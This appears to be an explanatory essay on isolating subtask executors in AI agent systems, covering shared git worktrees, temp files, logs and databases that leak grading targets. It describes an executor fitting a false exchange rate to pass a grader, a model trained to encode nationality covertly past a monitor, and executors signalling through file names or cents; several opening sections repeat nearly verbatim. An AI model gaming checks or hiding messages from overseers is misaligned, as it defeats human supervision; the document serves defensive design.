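# Shared Workspaces and the Isolation of Subtask Executors in AI Agent Systems

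## Why subtask executors are isolated, and what a separate prompt leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by reading and writing files, running commands, querying databases or operating a browser. In many agent systems, a planner (a person or a model) splits a large task into subtasks and gives each to an executor, a separate model run that products often call a subagent. The executor starts from a brief, which is the text and inputs the planner chose to give it, and returns a result. Combining the results into one is called integration.

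Most builders split work for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for its hosted agent service, recommends delegation for independent pieces that can run at the same time, for specialists with their own instructions and tools, and for hard subtasks that need a stronger model. Giving each executor its own conversation also keeps irrelevant text out of its context. None of these reasons requires secrecy, since an executor that learned the whole plan would still finish just as fast.

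Some designers withhold the overall task from subtask executors so that the answer comes only from the steps they approved, known as the endorsed decomposition. An executor that knows what the final result should be can adjust its own part to produce that result, in which case the steps no longer explain it. The executor can't do this if it doesn't know the expected result.

But an executor with tools can read more than its prompt. Its workspace, meaning everything it can read or change through those tools, may hold the full assignment, the grading material and the other executors' output. A planner can leave this information out of the prompt and still start the executor in a directory that contains it.

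### A revenue report with two wrong steps

In an example with invented figures, a planner splits a quarterly revenue report into three subtasks. One executor decides which of the company's dollar accounts count as revenue and totals them. Another converts the euro revenue, EUR 200,000, into dollars. A third adds the two figures. A grader then compares the report with the known correct total, $712,000.

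The classification executor misses a $12,000 account and delivers $480,000 instead of $492,000. The currency executor uses the correct rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro and gets $220,000. The report totals $700,000 and fails. This failure is useful because a reviewer now knows that $12,000 is missing and can look for it.

Suppose the currency executor can read both the expected total and the file with the $480,000. It can work out that its own figure must be $232,000 for the total to match, divide by 200,000, and use a rate of 1.16. The report then comes to $712,000 and passes, but two steps are now wrong instead of one. The executor might do this without malice, by looking for a rate that fits (another date, a bank's retail rate with the fee included) and concluding that it has corrected a mistake.

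If the company keeps using the 1.16 rate and next quarter's euro revenue is EUR 300,000 with the market rate unchanged, the conversion step will overstate revenue by $18,000. Because of this quarter's passing grade, nobody will suspect the error.

### Judging steps and judging results

The grader in the example does outcome grading, which means it judges only the end result. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps that led to the result. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, the research organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, places the two at opposite ends of a scale, with most real systems in between. Ought argued that anyone who cannot go by results has to ask whether each part is structurally the right thing to do. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood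 its modules and its deployment plan.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce no outcome in time to grade, and a system that optimises for an outcome measure may game it. Ought also conceded that a developer can almost always do better on any single metric by tuning all the parts together against the final score. However, this tuning "messes with the meaning of the components". In the revenue report, the step is still labelled "convert at the market rate", but it has become "supply whatever number makes the report pass".

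Recent evidence suggests that outcome grades let many faulty steps through. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-scored runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers under a written policy. Across the three models tested (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3), between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as an action against the policy or a false statement about it. I would not rely on the exact shares, because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the models tested, and the same analysis found errors in the benchmark itself.

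## Why subtask executors are isolated, and what a separate prompt leaves open

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading and writing files, running commands, querying databases or operating a browser. Many agent systems divide a large job among several model runs. A planner, which may be a person or a model, splits the job into subtasks and gives each to an executor, a separate run often called a subagent in products. The executor starts from a brief, meaning the text and inputs the planner chose to give it, and returns a result. Integration means combining the executors' results into one.

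Most builders split work for practical reasons. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for its hosted agent service, recommends delegation for independent pieces that can run at the same time, for specialists with their own instructions and tools, and for hard subtasks that need a stronger model. Giving each executor a separate conversation also spares it irrelevant text. None of these reasons requires secrecy, since an executor that learned the whole plan would still finish just as fast.

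Some designers withhold the overall task so that executors can't aim for a particular final result. They want the answer to come only from the steps they have approved, the endorsed decomposition. An executor that knows what the final result should be can adjust its own part until the whole comes out right, and the steps then no longer explain the result.

But an executor with tools can read more than its prompt. Its workspace, meaning everything it can read or change through those tools, may hold the full assignment, the grading material and the other executors' output. A planner can withhold information from the prompt and still start the executor in a directory that contains it.

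### A revenue report with two wrong steps

In an example with invented figures, a planner splits a quarterly revenue report into three subtasks. One executor decides which of the company's dollar accounts count as revenue and totals them. Another converts the euro revenue, EUR 200,000, into dollars. A third adds the two figures. A grader then compares the report with the known correct total, $712,000.

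The classification executor misses an account worth $12,000 and delivers $480,000 instead of $492,000. The currency executor uses the correct rate of 1.10 dollars to the euro and correctly gets $220,000. The report totals $700,000 and fails. This failure is useful because a reviewer now knows that $12,000 is missing and can look for it.

Suppose the currency executor can read both the expected total and the file with the $480,000. It can work out that its conversion must come to $232,000, divide by 200,000, and use a rate of 1.16. The report then totals $712,000 and passes, but it now has two wrong steps instead of one. The executor might do this without malice, by looking for a rate that fits (another date, a bank's retail rate with the fee included) and concluding that it has corrected a mistake.

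If the company keeps using the 1.16 rate and the market rate doesn't change, the conversion step will overstate revenue by $18,000 next quarter on euro revenue of EUR 300,000. Everyone will have reason not to suspect that step because this quarter's work passed.

### Judging steps and judging results

The grader in the example does outcome grading, which means it judges only the end result. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps a system took to reach that result. Ought, the research organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, placed the two at opposite ends of a scale in *The spectrum* (2022), with most real systems in between. Ought also argued that anyone who cannot go by results has to ask whether each part is structurally the right thing to do. For example, engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope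 to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring process. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, produce no outcome in time to grade, and a system that optimises for an outcome measure may game it. Ought also conceded that a developer can almost always do better on any single metric by tuning all the parts together against the final score. But this tuning "messes with the meaning of the components". In the revenue report, the step still labelled "convert at the market rate" now supplies whatever number makes the report pass.

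Recent evidence indicates that grading only outcomes misses many faulty steps. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-scored runs on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers under a written policy. Across the three models tested (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3), between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained a violation, such as an action against the policy or a false statement about it. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models under test, and the same analysis found errors in the benchmark itself. The runs also used single agents, with no split task and no target to aim at. But for split tasks too, an acceptable end state is weak evidence about the steps that led to it.

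### Subquestions in separate contexts

The practice of withholding the larger question is older than tool-using agents. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* traces process supervision mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by way of the writer Holden Karnofsky and Ought. Ought pursued it under the name factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or models can solve complex problems through small, self-contained subtasks. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call a subtask self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the broader context, as when a person solves one piece of a physics problem without knowing that the problem is about physics.

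In 2018 Ought tried both a shared and a separated arrangement, with people as the executors. In the relay experiment, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, working in a Google document and a code editor that the next player inherited. Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One chain ran to 41 players and still failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that nobody had time to find.

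The other arrangement, a web app called Mosaic, showed each participant only one node in a tree of questions. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) reports that the app enforced this with a budget of about 90 seconds per node in most sessions, and later with a cap on the characters going in and out, such as 400. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought called both experiments exploratory, and the tasks differed, so the results are weak evidence about which arrangement is better. They are an early indication that separating participants made the work take roughly ten times as long.

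*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in language models by comparing several ways of getting a model to reason before it answers. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one pass. In factored decomposition, it splits the question into subquestions, answers each in a fresh context, and then answers the original question from the collected subanswers. To test how much the model relied on influences it did not mention, the researchers added biasing features to the input, such as an answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points under chain of thought and by 3.6 points under factored decomposition.

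In a third condition, the model wrote subquestions and answered them all in one context, and accuracy fell by 16.0 points, more than under plain chain of thought. On this measure, splitting the question did not help by itself, and the benefit came from the separate contexts. Factored decomposition was less accurate on ordinary questions, scoring 81.8% against 86.0% for chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also state that the subquestions must not carry over the biasing feature. Likewise, a separate context does not isolate an executor from the target if the planner writes the target into the brief.

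*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), an Ought paper about repairing multi-step language-model programs one failing step at a time, gives the clearest explanation of why a step should lack information. If a model writes out its reasoning and then its answer, an observer cannot tell whether the answer depended on the reasoning. But if one call produces the reasoning and another solves the task from it, "without other information that it could use to directly solve the task", then the reasoning was part of the causal chain that led to the answer. The currency executor that can see the expected total violates this condition, because it can reach its number without using the exchange rate.

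The models in these two papers are several generations old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The causal argument does not depend on the model, but it assumes that a call can read nothing except its prompt. That assumption held in the subquestion experiments but fails for agents with tools.

### Separate prompts, one container

Builders use "isolated" for different properties, which causes much confusion. Context isolation keeps the overall task and the other executors' conversations out of an executor's prompt. Environment isolation keeps the same information out of the workspace the executor can access. Overwrite protection stops executors from damaging each other's work, whether or not they can read it. A system can have any one of these without the others.

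David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, describe a system for finding security holes in web applications that isolates its agents' contexts but not their environment. A coordinator delegates to what they call sandbox agents, each with its own prompt and memory. All the agents on one job run in a single Docker container, a restricted place to run code with its own files. David and Gervais explicitly distinguish "LLM context isolation" from "system state sharing" and want both, because separate prompts help each agent focus and the common container lets agents reuse installed tools, login cookies, downloaded files and earlier findings. This seems a sensible design for finding security holes, though it was not meant for supervising the agents' steps.

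Anthropic's hosted service follows the same pattern. According to its documentation, all agents in a session share the sandbox, the filesystem and the stored credentials, while each runs in its own "context-isolated" thread. A developer can restrict which outside tool servers a predefined agent connects to, but the credentials apply to the whole session. An agent that the lead agent defines on the spot gets the lead agent's tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents the shared filesystem as a feature that lets specialists work in parallel. The currency executor can therefore open the file with the $480,000, even though its thread is "context-isolated".

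Overwrite protection is the easiest property to mistake for secrecy, because it also gives each executor its own directory. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, subagents can read upstream context under managed permissions but can write only inside their own sandbox. Their results reach peers after validation and approval by a central orchestrator. This prevents file conflicts and records which agent wrote what, but it deliberately leaves upstream work readable. Git worktrees, which are extra working directories that share one repository's stored history, are another common case of overwrite protection.

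Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago by isolating processes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that each process has its own memory, file handles and network ports, and passes results to other processes only through explicit channels. The agents it examined had no deliberate equivalent. Even their context was not isolated, because successive tool calls all shared one model context.

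### What counts as a leak

A leak is information about the overall task or another subtask that reaches an executor beyond what its brief allows. Finding one requires comparing what the executor could conclude from its brief alone with what it can conclude from the brief and the workspace together. The leak is whatever the workspace adds about what the brief withholds, and a trace is any file, log or database row that carries this information.

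Computer security has a precise version of this idea, called noninterference. As *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts it, the classical question is whether variation in a protected input can affect an observable output, and later work adds a list of permitted flows. Adapted to executors, with b for the brief, s for the withheld facts and V(b, s) for everything the executor can read, there is no leak if

V(b, s) = V(b, s′)

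for any two versions s and s′ of the withheld facts that are both compatible with the brief, leaving aside what the designer has chosen to permit. In practice: keep the currency executor's brief as it is, change the expected total from $712,000 to $750,000 wherever it occurs, and see whether anything the executor can open has changed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a counterpart for conversations between agents. Two different conversations look the same to an observer if both carry labels that the observer may not see, so the observer learns nothing about the messages behind them.

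This definition concerns what an executor can read. Whether executors open such files and act on them is an empirical question. What an executor guesses from its brief does not count as a leak. An executor told to convert EUR 200,000 at the quarter-end rate will guess that it is working on company accounts, and the planner accepted that when it wrote the brief.

Traces can also combine. Give the currency executor only the expected total, and with r for the exchange rate it knows that

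dollar revenue + 200,000 × r = 712,000,

which is one equation with two unknowns. It cannot pick the rate that makes the report pass, because it does not know what the classification executor delivered. Give it only the $480,000 file, and it has the other figure but no target. With both, r = (712,000 − 480,000) / 200,000 = 1.16. Each trace is a leak under the definition, since each carries withheld information, yet neither is enough to bend the step. A reviewer who goes through the directory file by file, asking of each whether it would let the executor fake a pass, will clear both.

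The effect of a trace also depends on which executor finds it. The adding executor is given the $480,000 and the $220,000 for its task, so it needs only the expected total to slip in a $12,000 "adjustment". The classification executor can see from the expected total and the converted euro figure that it is $12,000 short. It might go back and find the account it missed, in which case the leak improves the answer, but it might equally relabel a $12,000 loan repayment as revenue. A designer who wants the benefit can put the information in the brief and check what the executor does with it.

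"Leak" has a related meaning in privacy research, where it refers to sensitive data reaching someone who should not have it. *AgentLeak* (2026) measured leaks in 27.2% of final outputs from multi-agent systems, against 43.2% for single agents. Counting messages between agents and shared memory as well raised exposure in the multi-agent systems to 68.9%. An audit of final outputs alone would therefore have wrongly ranked the multi-agent systems as leaking less than single agents.

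### Stumbling, searching and signalling

How much separation a designer needs depends on how hard the executors are likely to try to find or share information. An executor may stumble on a trace during ordinary work, such as when it lists the directory to find the rate table and sees a file called `expected_total_712000.csv`. It may also search for information that its subtask does not require, for example by opening the grading script or another executor's folder. Executors may also signal by deliberately leaving information for each other. For example, if the classification executor doubts its figure, it might name its output file `revenue_maybe_12k_short`.

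Tidying the directory keeps executors from coming across files they weren't meant to see, but it does little against a deliberate search. Only an enforced limit will stop that, such as removing the file or denying the executor permission to read it. Even then, executors whose results feed into one another need some channel, and they can use the permitted results to signal. For example, the cents in $480,000.12 could encode a message. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict the format of what passes between executors, including the number of decimal places.

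There is less evidence about leaks that take more deliberate effort. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that exchange data between users, covers only unintentional leakage among cooperative agents. It also tests each task separately, so it does not measure whether information from one task surfaces in another.

Reinforcement learning has produced something close to signalling. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor checked for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected how the loan performed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality covertly in the first step and use it in the second. The same model was sender and receiver, and it was trained on both steps together. Two executors that had never trained together would find it harder to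 develop a shared code, although they could still write each other plain notes.

### Alternatives to withholding, and a cost

Checking a step is the simplest alternative to withholding information that might lead an executor to adjust its result to fit the grade. A reviewer who compares the currency executor's 1.16 with the published rate for that date finds 1.10 and rejects the conversion, which restores the $700,000 failure that points to the missing account. This check would also catch an innocent typing error, which isolation can't prevent. But it needs an outside standard, and few are as good as a published exchange rate. Deciding whether an account counts as revenue can take judgement, and a reviewer may have to redo that work to check it. Isolation is mostly worthwhile for steps like this.

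Another alternative is to remove the incentive to distort the step. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps that were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient". The two errors in the revenue report meet the quoted condition. The incorrect $480,000 with a correct conversion gives $700,000 and fails, the correct $492,000 with the false conversion gives $724,000 and fails, and only the two errors together pass. The rest of the definition fits less well because the classification error was honest.

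Their remedy is applied during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise the reward for its current action plus expected later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces those later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the outcome. A currency executor trained this way could be given both the total and the $480,000, and training would still give it no incentive to choose 1.16 unless the overseer approved of that choice. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and a model may have learned to seek passing grades elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because it might reduce performance. A builder who rents a model and cannot retrain it also cannot use MONA.

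Withholding context also creates a safety risk, because an executor that sees only part of a task may help with a task it would have refused if it had seen the whole. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o, first as a single agent and then as a planner with four specialists, each limited to one kind of browser action. The share of harmful tasks completed rose from 10% to 31%. The narrow briefs explain only part of this rise, since refusals at the planning stage also fell, from 75% to 45%. But once a task had got past the planner, the specialists refused in only 2% of cases. Other designs gave different results. When one executor replaced the four specialists, the completion rate was 5% or less, and in a code-writing test specialists refused about a third of the requests. A designer who narrows the briefs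 should therefore have the planner or a separate reviewer, who can see the whole task, judge whether it is harmful.

For the revenue report, most of what each executor should see follows from the arithmetic. The "may see" column lists information that helps with doing or checking the work without revealing the target.

| Executor | Must see | May see | Must not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The dollar accounts; the rules for what counts as revenue | Last quarter's list of revenue accounts, without amounts | The expected total of $712,000; the converted euro figure; the grading script |
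| Currency conversion | The amount of EUR 200,000; the date; the approved source for the rate | The report's rounding rule | The expected total of $712,000; the $480,000 file; the grading script |
| Adding up | The two delivered figures, $480,000 and $220,000 | The rate used and its source, for a second check | The expected total of $712,000; the grading script |

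## What shared files and repositories reveal

Suppose the planner of the revenue report keeps the whole job in one directory and starts the currency executor there. The brief is careful: it asks for EUR 200,000 in dollars at the approved quarter-end rate, and mentions neither the expected total of $712,000 nor the $480,000 from the classification executor. The executor may still come across both figures in the course of ordinary work. (The file names below are as invented as the report.)

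### From the folder name to the process list

The path of the working directory can reveal the larger task to an executor, because many agent tools put the path in the prompt and any shell can print it. For example, `/jobs/q3-revenue-report/2-of-3-convert-eur` shows that the executor's figure goes into a revenue report and that there are two other steps. The planner can call the folder `/jobs/a7f3` instead without affecting the work. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a new worktree goes under `.claude/worktrees/<name>` on a branch called `worktree-<name>`, so a descriptive name appears in both the path and the branch name. If the user gives no name, Claude Code generates one that reveals nothing about the task, such as `bright-running-fox`.

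A `PLAN.md` file would list all three subtasks and probably the expected total, and the currency executor doesn't need it. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` are harder to remove, because agents load them automatically and they often hold rules the executor needs, like how to round. Putting a censored copy in the executor's worktree doesn't work in Claude Code, because a subagent with its own worktree takes its starting instruction files from the main conversation. If the main `CLAUDE.md` contains the plan, the subagent's prompt will too, and even context isolation fails. It is safer to keep only general rules in these files.

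Developers also write plans and notes into the workspace on purpose. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. Seven kept text files of decisions and outcomes that they could feed into the next session. One had a file for each task with its plans, attempts, progress and remaining work. In the revenue report, such a notebook might contain the line "dollar accounts: 480,000, possibly one missing". An executor trying to make the total fit would find that line more useful than the figure alone. The planner can keep the notebook elsewhere, but it must then copy what each executor needs into that executor's brief.

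The planner can deliver the file with the $480,000 to the adding executor alone. A shared directory also exposes each executor's drafts to the others before the planner has received them. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Kimi Code set 20 subagents to rebuild the commands of seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. When time ran out, 18 were still working, and five of those had already written source files to the shared workspace without reporting that they were done. Any other subagent could have built on that unchecked code.

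Tests and expected outputs are the most damaging files in the example, since `tests/expected_total.json` contains the target. The planner can keep the final test out of the directory and run it after the executors finish. The currency executor then needs another check on its work, such as a test that EUR 100 at a rate of 1.10 comes to $110. This split is not always possible. In the seqtk run, each subagent had to compare its commands with a finished copy of the program, which also showed how every other command behaved. Without that copy, the subagents would have had only the documentation.

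Temporary files are easy to overlook because they usually sit in `/tmp`, outside the project, so giving each executor its own project folder does not separate these files. If the classification executor saves an intermediate table as `/tmp/revenue_usd.csv`, the currency executor will see it when it lists the directory. Giving each executor a private temporary directory prevents most of this without affecting the work, although some programs have `/tmp` hard-coded and will ignore the private directory.

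Logs can contain anything an executor typed, read or printed, up to whole conversations. ParallelPilot, the monitoring tool that Long and colleagues built, keeps files on the developer's machine with raw records of each session, a medium-length memory and a short summary, which help the developer catch up after an interruption. An executor running under the same user account without a sandbox could probably open these files too. The currency executor needs its own error messages but not other agents' logs, so the planner can store those logs where executors can't access them.

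Build caches can remain after their source file is deleted. When one Python script imports another, Python normally saves a compiled copy of the imported script, including its constants, in a folder called `__pycache__`. If a planner deletes `grade.py` but leaves this folder, the number 712000 may still be in it. The testing tool pytest also stores the names of the tests that failed last time, and a name such as `test_total[712000]` includes the expected value. Rebuilding deleted caches takes negligible time for a currency conversion, but it can take long enough for a large program that builders want executors to share them.

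An executor also inherits environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives from whatever started it. If the planner set `EXPECTED_TOTAL=712000` for the grader, the executor may get it too. The executor may need some other variable, such as the key to the exchange-rate service, so the planner should pass it a short explicit list. Projects often keep such settings in a `.env` file that git does not track, so a new worktree starts without that file. However, Claude Code copies it into every worktree, including those of subagents, if the project has a `.worktreeinclude` file that lists it.

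Finally, the executor can list the running processes. On an ordinary Linux machine, this list includes the full command that started each program, so the executor can read `python grade.py --expected 712000` while the grader runs. Running the executor in a container with its own process list hides other programs' commands, and an executor converting currency doesn't need to see them.

### What a git worktree shares

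Many builders give each executor a separate git worktree. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit refers to a snapshot of the files and records an author, a date and a message. Git keeps the contents of the files as objects in a common store, and branches and tags are names that point to commits.

A worktree has its own copy of the files, its own HEAD (the record of which commit or branch is checked out) and its own index (the changes staged for the next commit). According to the Git manual (2025), it shares everything else with the main repository, except for a few similar per-worktree files. Separate copies are enough to keep the classification executor and the currency executor from overwriting each other's edits.

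It does little to keep either from reading the other's work. Say that the classification executor works on a branch called `classify` and has committed its result. From its own directory, the currency executor can run:

- `git worktree list`, which prints the path and branch of every worktree;
- `git log --all`, which prints the commit messages on all branches, including perhaps "Dollar revenue: 480,000, may be short";
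- `git show classify:revenue.csv`, which prints the file itself.

These are everyday commands, and a coding agent might run the first two just to orient itself. Git also provides special paths for looking up another worktree's HEAD. If someone locks a worktree and gives a reason, git stores the reason as plain text in the shared directory. Worktrees also share the configuration file by default, and it normally includes the address of the remote, the copy of the repository from which everyone fetches.

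Uncommitted work is only slightly better hidden. `git add` writes a file's contents to the shared store even if no commit follows. `git worktree list` also shows the path of the other worktree, so an executor can open the files there directly unless permissions or a sandbox prevent it.

A deleted file stays in the repository's history. If a planner commits the removal of `expected_total.json`, the previous commit still contains the old version, and the new commit's message points to it. Coding agents have retrieved answers from repository history in benchmark tests.

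Anthropic lists four checks that Claude Code adds for sessions and subagents in worktrees. They cover edits to files in the main checkout (the original working directory), commands that run from there, commands that redirect git there, and commands too obscure for Claude Code to verify what git would do. None covers reading files. Since the default worktree lies inside the repository, an executor can reach the main checkout with a path like `../../../expected_total.json`. The files there may include some that the new worktree lacks because git does not track them. The worktree does not block such reads, though separate permission or sandbox settings can.

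Permission approvals leave a smaller trace. If a user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the rule in the main checkout, where it applies to all the repository's worktrees. A rule that quotes the grading command could contain the target.

### Clones and plain exports

A clone is a separate copy of the repository with its own object store. A full clone normally includes all the branches, tags and history that existed when the planner made it. Its main advantage over a worktree is that the currency executor does not see later commits by the classification executor until it fetches them. According to Git's manual for cloning, it can do that with one command if the remote is reachable.

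The planner can limit what the clone contains. `--single-branch` restricts it to the history of one branch, `--depth 1` cuts that history to the latest commit, and `--no-tags` leaves out the tags. The executor then gets the current files and one commit message. But when the planner clones from a path on the same machine, as many local agent setups do, git by default ignores `--depth` and copies or links everything in the object store, whichever branch the planner asked for. The clone then still contains the other executors' files, although no branch name leads to them. Adding `--no-local` makes git use its normal transfer, which respects both the branch and depth limits.

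Three other `git clone` options save disk space or network traffic, but an executor that can reach the source repository can still read what they seem to leave out. `--shared` makes a clone that borrows its objects from the original, so the executor needs read access to the whole original store. `--sparse` checks out only the top-level files at first, but the executor can check out the rest with another git command. `--filter=blob:none` leaves out file contents, which git downloads when it needs them.

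A plain export contains files without the repository's branches, old versions or commit messages. The command `git archive` packs the files of one commit, or only the paths that the planner names. The currency executor could receive a folder with the euro amount, the date and the rounding rule. If the planner exports a commit, git stores the commit's ID in the archive, which identifies the exact version to anyone who can reach the repository. According to Git's manual, exporting the commit's file tree instead avoids this.

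The planner can also mark files with the attribute `export-ignore`, and git will leave them out of the export. But these marks are normally stored in a tracked file, `.gitattributes`, and unless the planner excludes that file too, the executor receives a list of what it was not supposed to get. Git also accepts the marks in a private file in the `.git` directory, which is not exported. Naming only the paths the executor needs is simpler and less likely to go wrong.

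The table assumes that the planner used `--no-local` for the one-branch clone and that the executor has no way outside git to access the original directory.

| Method | Files in the starting commit | Other branches and tags | Older versions and messages | Other executors' later commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worktree | All | All | All | As soon as they exist |
| Full clone | All | Those present at cloning | All | After a fetch |
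| One branch, depth 1, no tags | All | None at first | The latest message only | If the executor can reach the remote and asks for them |
| Export of chosen paths | Only those chosen | None | None, except perhaps a commit ID | None |

If the expected total is in a tracked file in the starting commit, a worktree or either kind of clone will put it in the executor's directory, no matter how little history comes with it.

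Whether an executor can work without the repository's history depends on the subtask. Converting a currency requires none of it, but finding when a bug entered a program may require years of it, and the planner then has to either accept the traces in that history or prepare a cleaned version. An executor given only an export also has no branch to push, so the planner must collect the changed files and copy them back into the repository.

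If an executor's clone has a reachable remote, other branches stay private only if the server refuses requests for them. Git's security notes advise against relying on this, because anyone who can fetch from a repository or push to it may be able to obtain data that its owner did not mean to share. Splitting a repository into namespaces does not control read access either. The notes recommend keeping private data in a separate repository. For the revenue report, the expected total and the grader would go in a repository that no executor can contact.

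Containers do not change this if every executor uses the same remote. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* describe an experiment in which Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler over two weeks. Each agent had its own container and clone. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by committing a small file to a folder called `current_tasks` and pushing it to a common repository, from which all the agents also pulled finished work. This was a sensible way to build a compiler, but it also let every agent see who was working on what and read all the code delivered so far.

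### Collisions between native subagents

The best recent evidence on shared workspaces concerns damage to files. Li and colleagues tested the built-in subagents of the coding agents Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3), in setups they chose in July 2026. They ran each agent on 354 tasks, once with subagents enabled and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. Most tasks were long, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, but 100 asked for a single fix in an existing repository.

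Subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31 but did not always improve results. On LoopsBench, the benchmark with the largest projects, Claude Code fully solved 6 of 28 tasks (21.4%) with subagents and 2 (7.1%) without them. On the single fixes, its success rate fell from 83% to 59% with subagents.

The researchers read all 1,062 runs with subagents enabled, comparing each with the matching run without them. Two annotators labelled every run independently, with fairly good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They found 804 instances of failure in 650 runs. The largest group, with 267 instances or 33.2% of all failures, concerned shared state and merging. Of these, 213 were concurrent writes, where agents changed the same or related files without coordination, and 54 (6.7% of all failures) were contamination of a shared environment.

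In one case of contamination, Claude Code was rebuilding a command-line tool called clog-cli. Two subagents, one working on Markdown output and the other on JSON, each chose `/tmp/t1` for their test files, and each deleted and recreated it. The JSON subagent replaced the Markdown subagent's files, and the Markdown subagent continued with the wrong ones without noticing. In another case, a subagent replaced the system's git program, and later commands in the same run used the altered version. Separate worktrees would not have prevented either case, because `/tmp` and the system's programs are outside the repository.

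The Markdown subagent stumbled on another executor's files and read them. But the study counts coordination failures, not cases where an executor learned the overall task. It labels the 54 contamination cases "artifact leakage", meaning that files and settings from one subagent's work spilled into another's. A subagent that opened the plan, learned the expected result and broke nothing would not be counted. Two subagents can also overwrite each other's files and learn nothing that their briefs withheld. The rate at which executors learn withheld information could therefore be higher or lower than 6.7%.

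Planners can also withhold too much. In the same annotations, another 75 failures (9.3%) concerned how context was managed across agents, including missing requirements and unclear agreements between parts. In one Kimi Code run, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Neither had a complete description of the interface, and the main agent had to reconcile the mismatch after nine tests failed. Giving both subagents that description would have revealed little, since it need not mention the overall task.

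### How developers keep parallel sessions apart

Eleven of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues split code and tasks so that parallel sessions would not touch each other's output. Some of them also used branches or worktrees, one so as not to "mess with other people's branches". Another stuck to a single branch because using several became confusing. Two developers kept parallel sessions in different projects. The remaining one accepted overlaps and resolved the merge conflicts afterwards.

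Nearly all the reasons they gave were about interference. The two who separated whole projects feared that sessions would "pollute each other's context and make conflicting changes", but they were worried about confusing an agent, not about telling it too much. The sample is small and comes from one research organisation, and half of it is PhD interns, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a setup hides information just because experienced developers use it.

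The rule that the UT Austin slides give for parallel work has the same limit. With R for the files that a task reads and W for those it writes, tasks A and B conflict if

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) ≠ ∅

or if the same holds with A and B swapped. In words, one task writes something that the other reads or writes. Now let the currency executor and the adding executor both read `expected_total.json`, with neither changing it. The rule finds no conflict, and the two can run side by side without damaging anything, yet both know the target. To catch this, the planner has to compare everything that each executor can read, including files that nobody writes to, with what its brief allows.

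## What shared databases, browsers, tools and memory reveal

Suppose the planner gives each executor working on the revenue report a separate folder without git history, and keeps the expected total and the grading script elsewhere. The currency executor can no longer open the other executors' files, but it may still query the company's accounting database, look up exchange rates in a browser, search company documents and read notes from earlier runs. If the others use the same services, it may find the $480,000 there.

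### Names, rows and counters in a database

An executor can learn about the larger job from a database before it reads any rows, because it usually has to list the tables and columns to write a query. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, treat these names as sensitive because they reveal what an organisation records. If the currency executor finds a table called `q3_report_check` with a column `expected_total`, it can infer that its figure goes into a quarterly report and that someone compares the total with a target. Denying it access to the rows doesn't hide the names. In PostgreSQL, for example, any user can by default list the tables and columns of the database it connects to. A separate database with only the euro amount and the date would hide the report's table and column names.

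If the executors store their results in a common table, the currency executor can read the $480,000 as soon as the classification executor saves it. Row-level security, which makes the database return only the rows a given user may see, can prevent this, but only if each executor logs in as a different user. Many systems give all their agents the same login.

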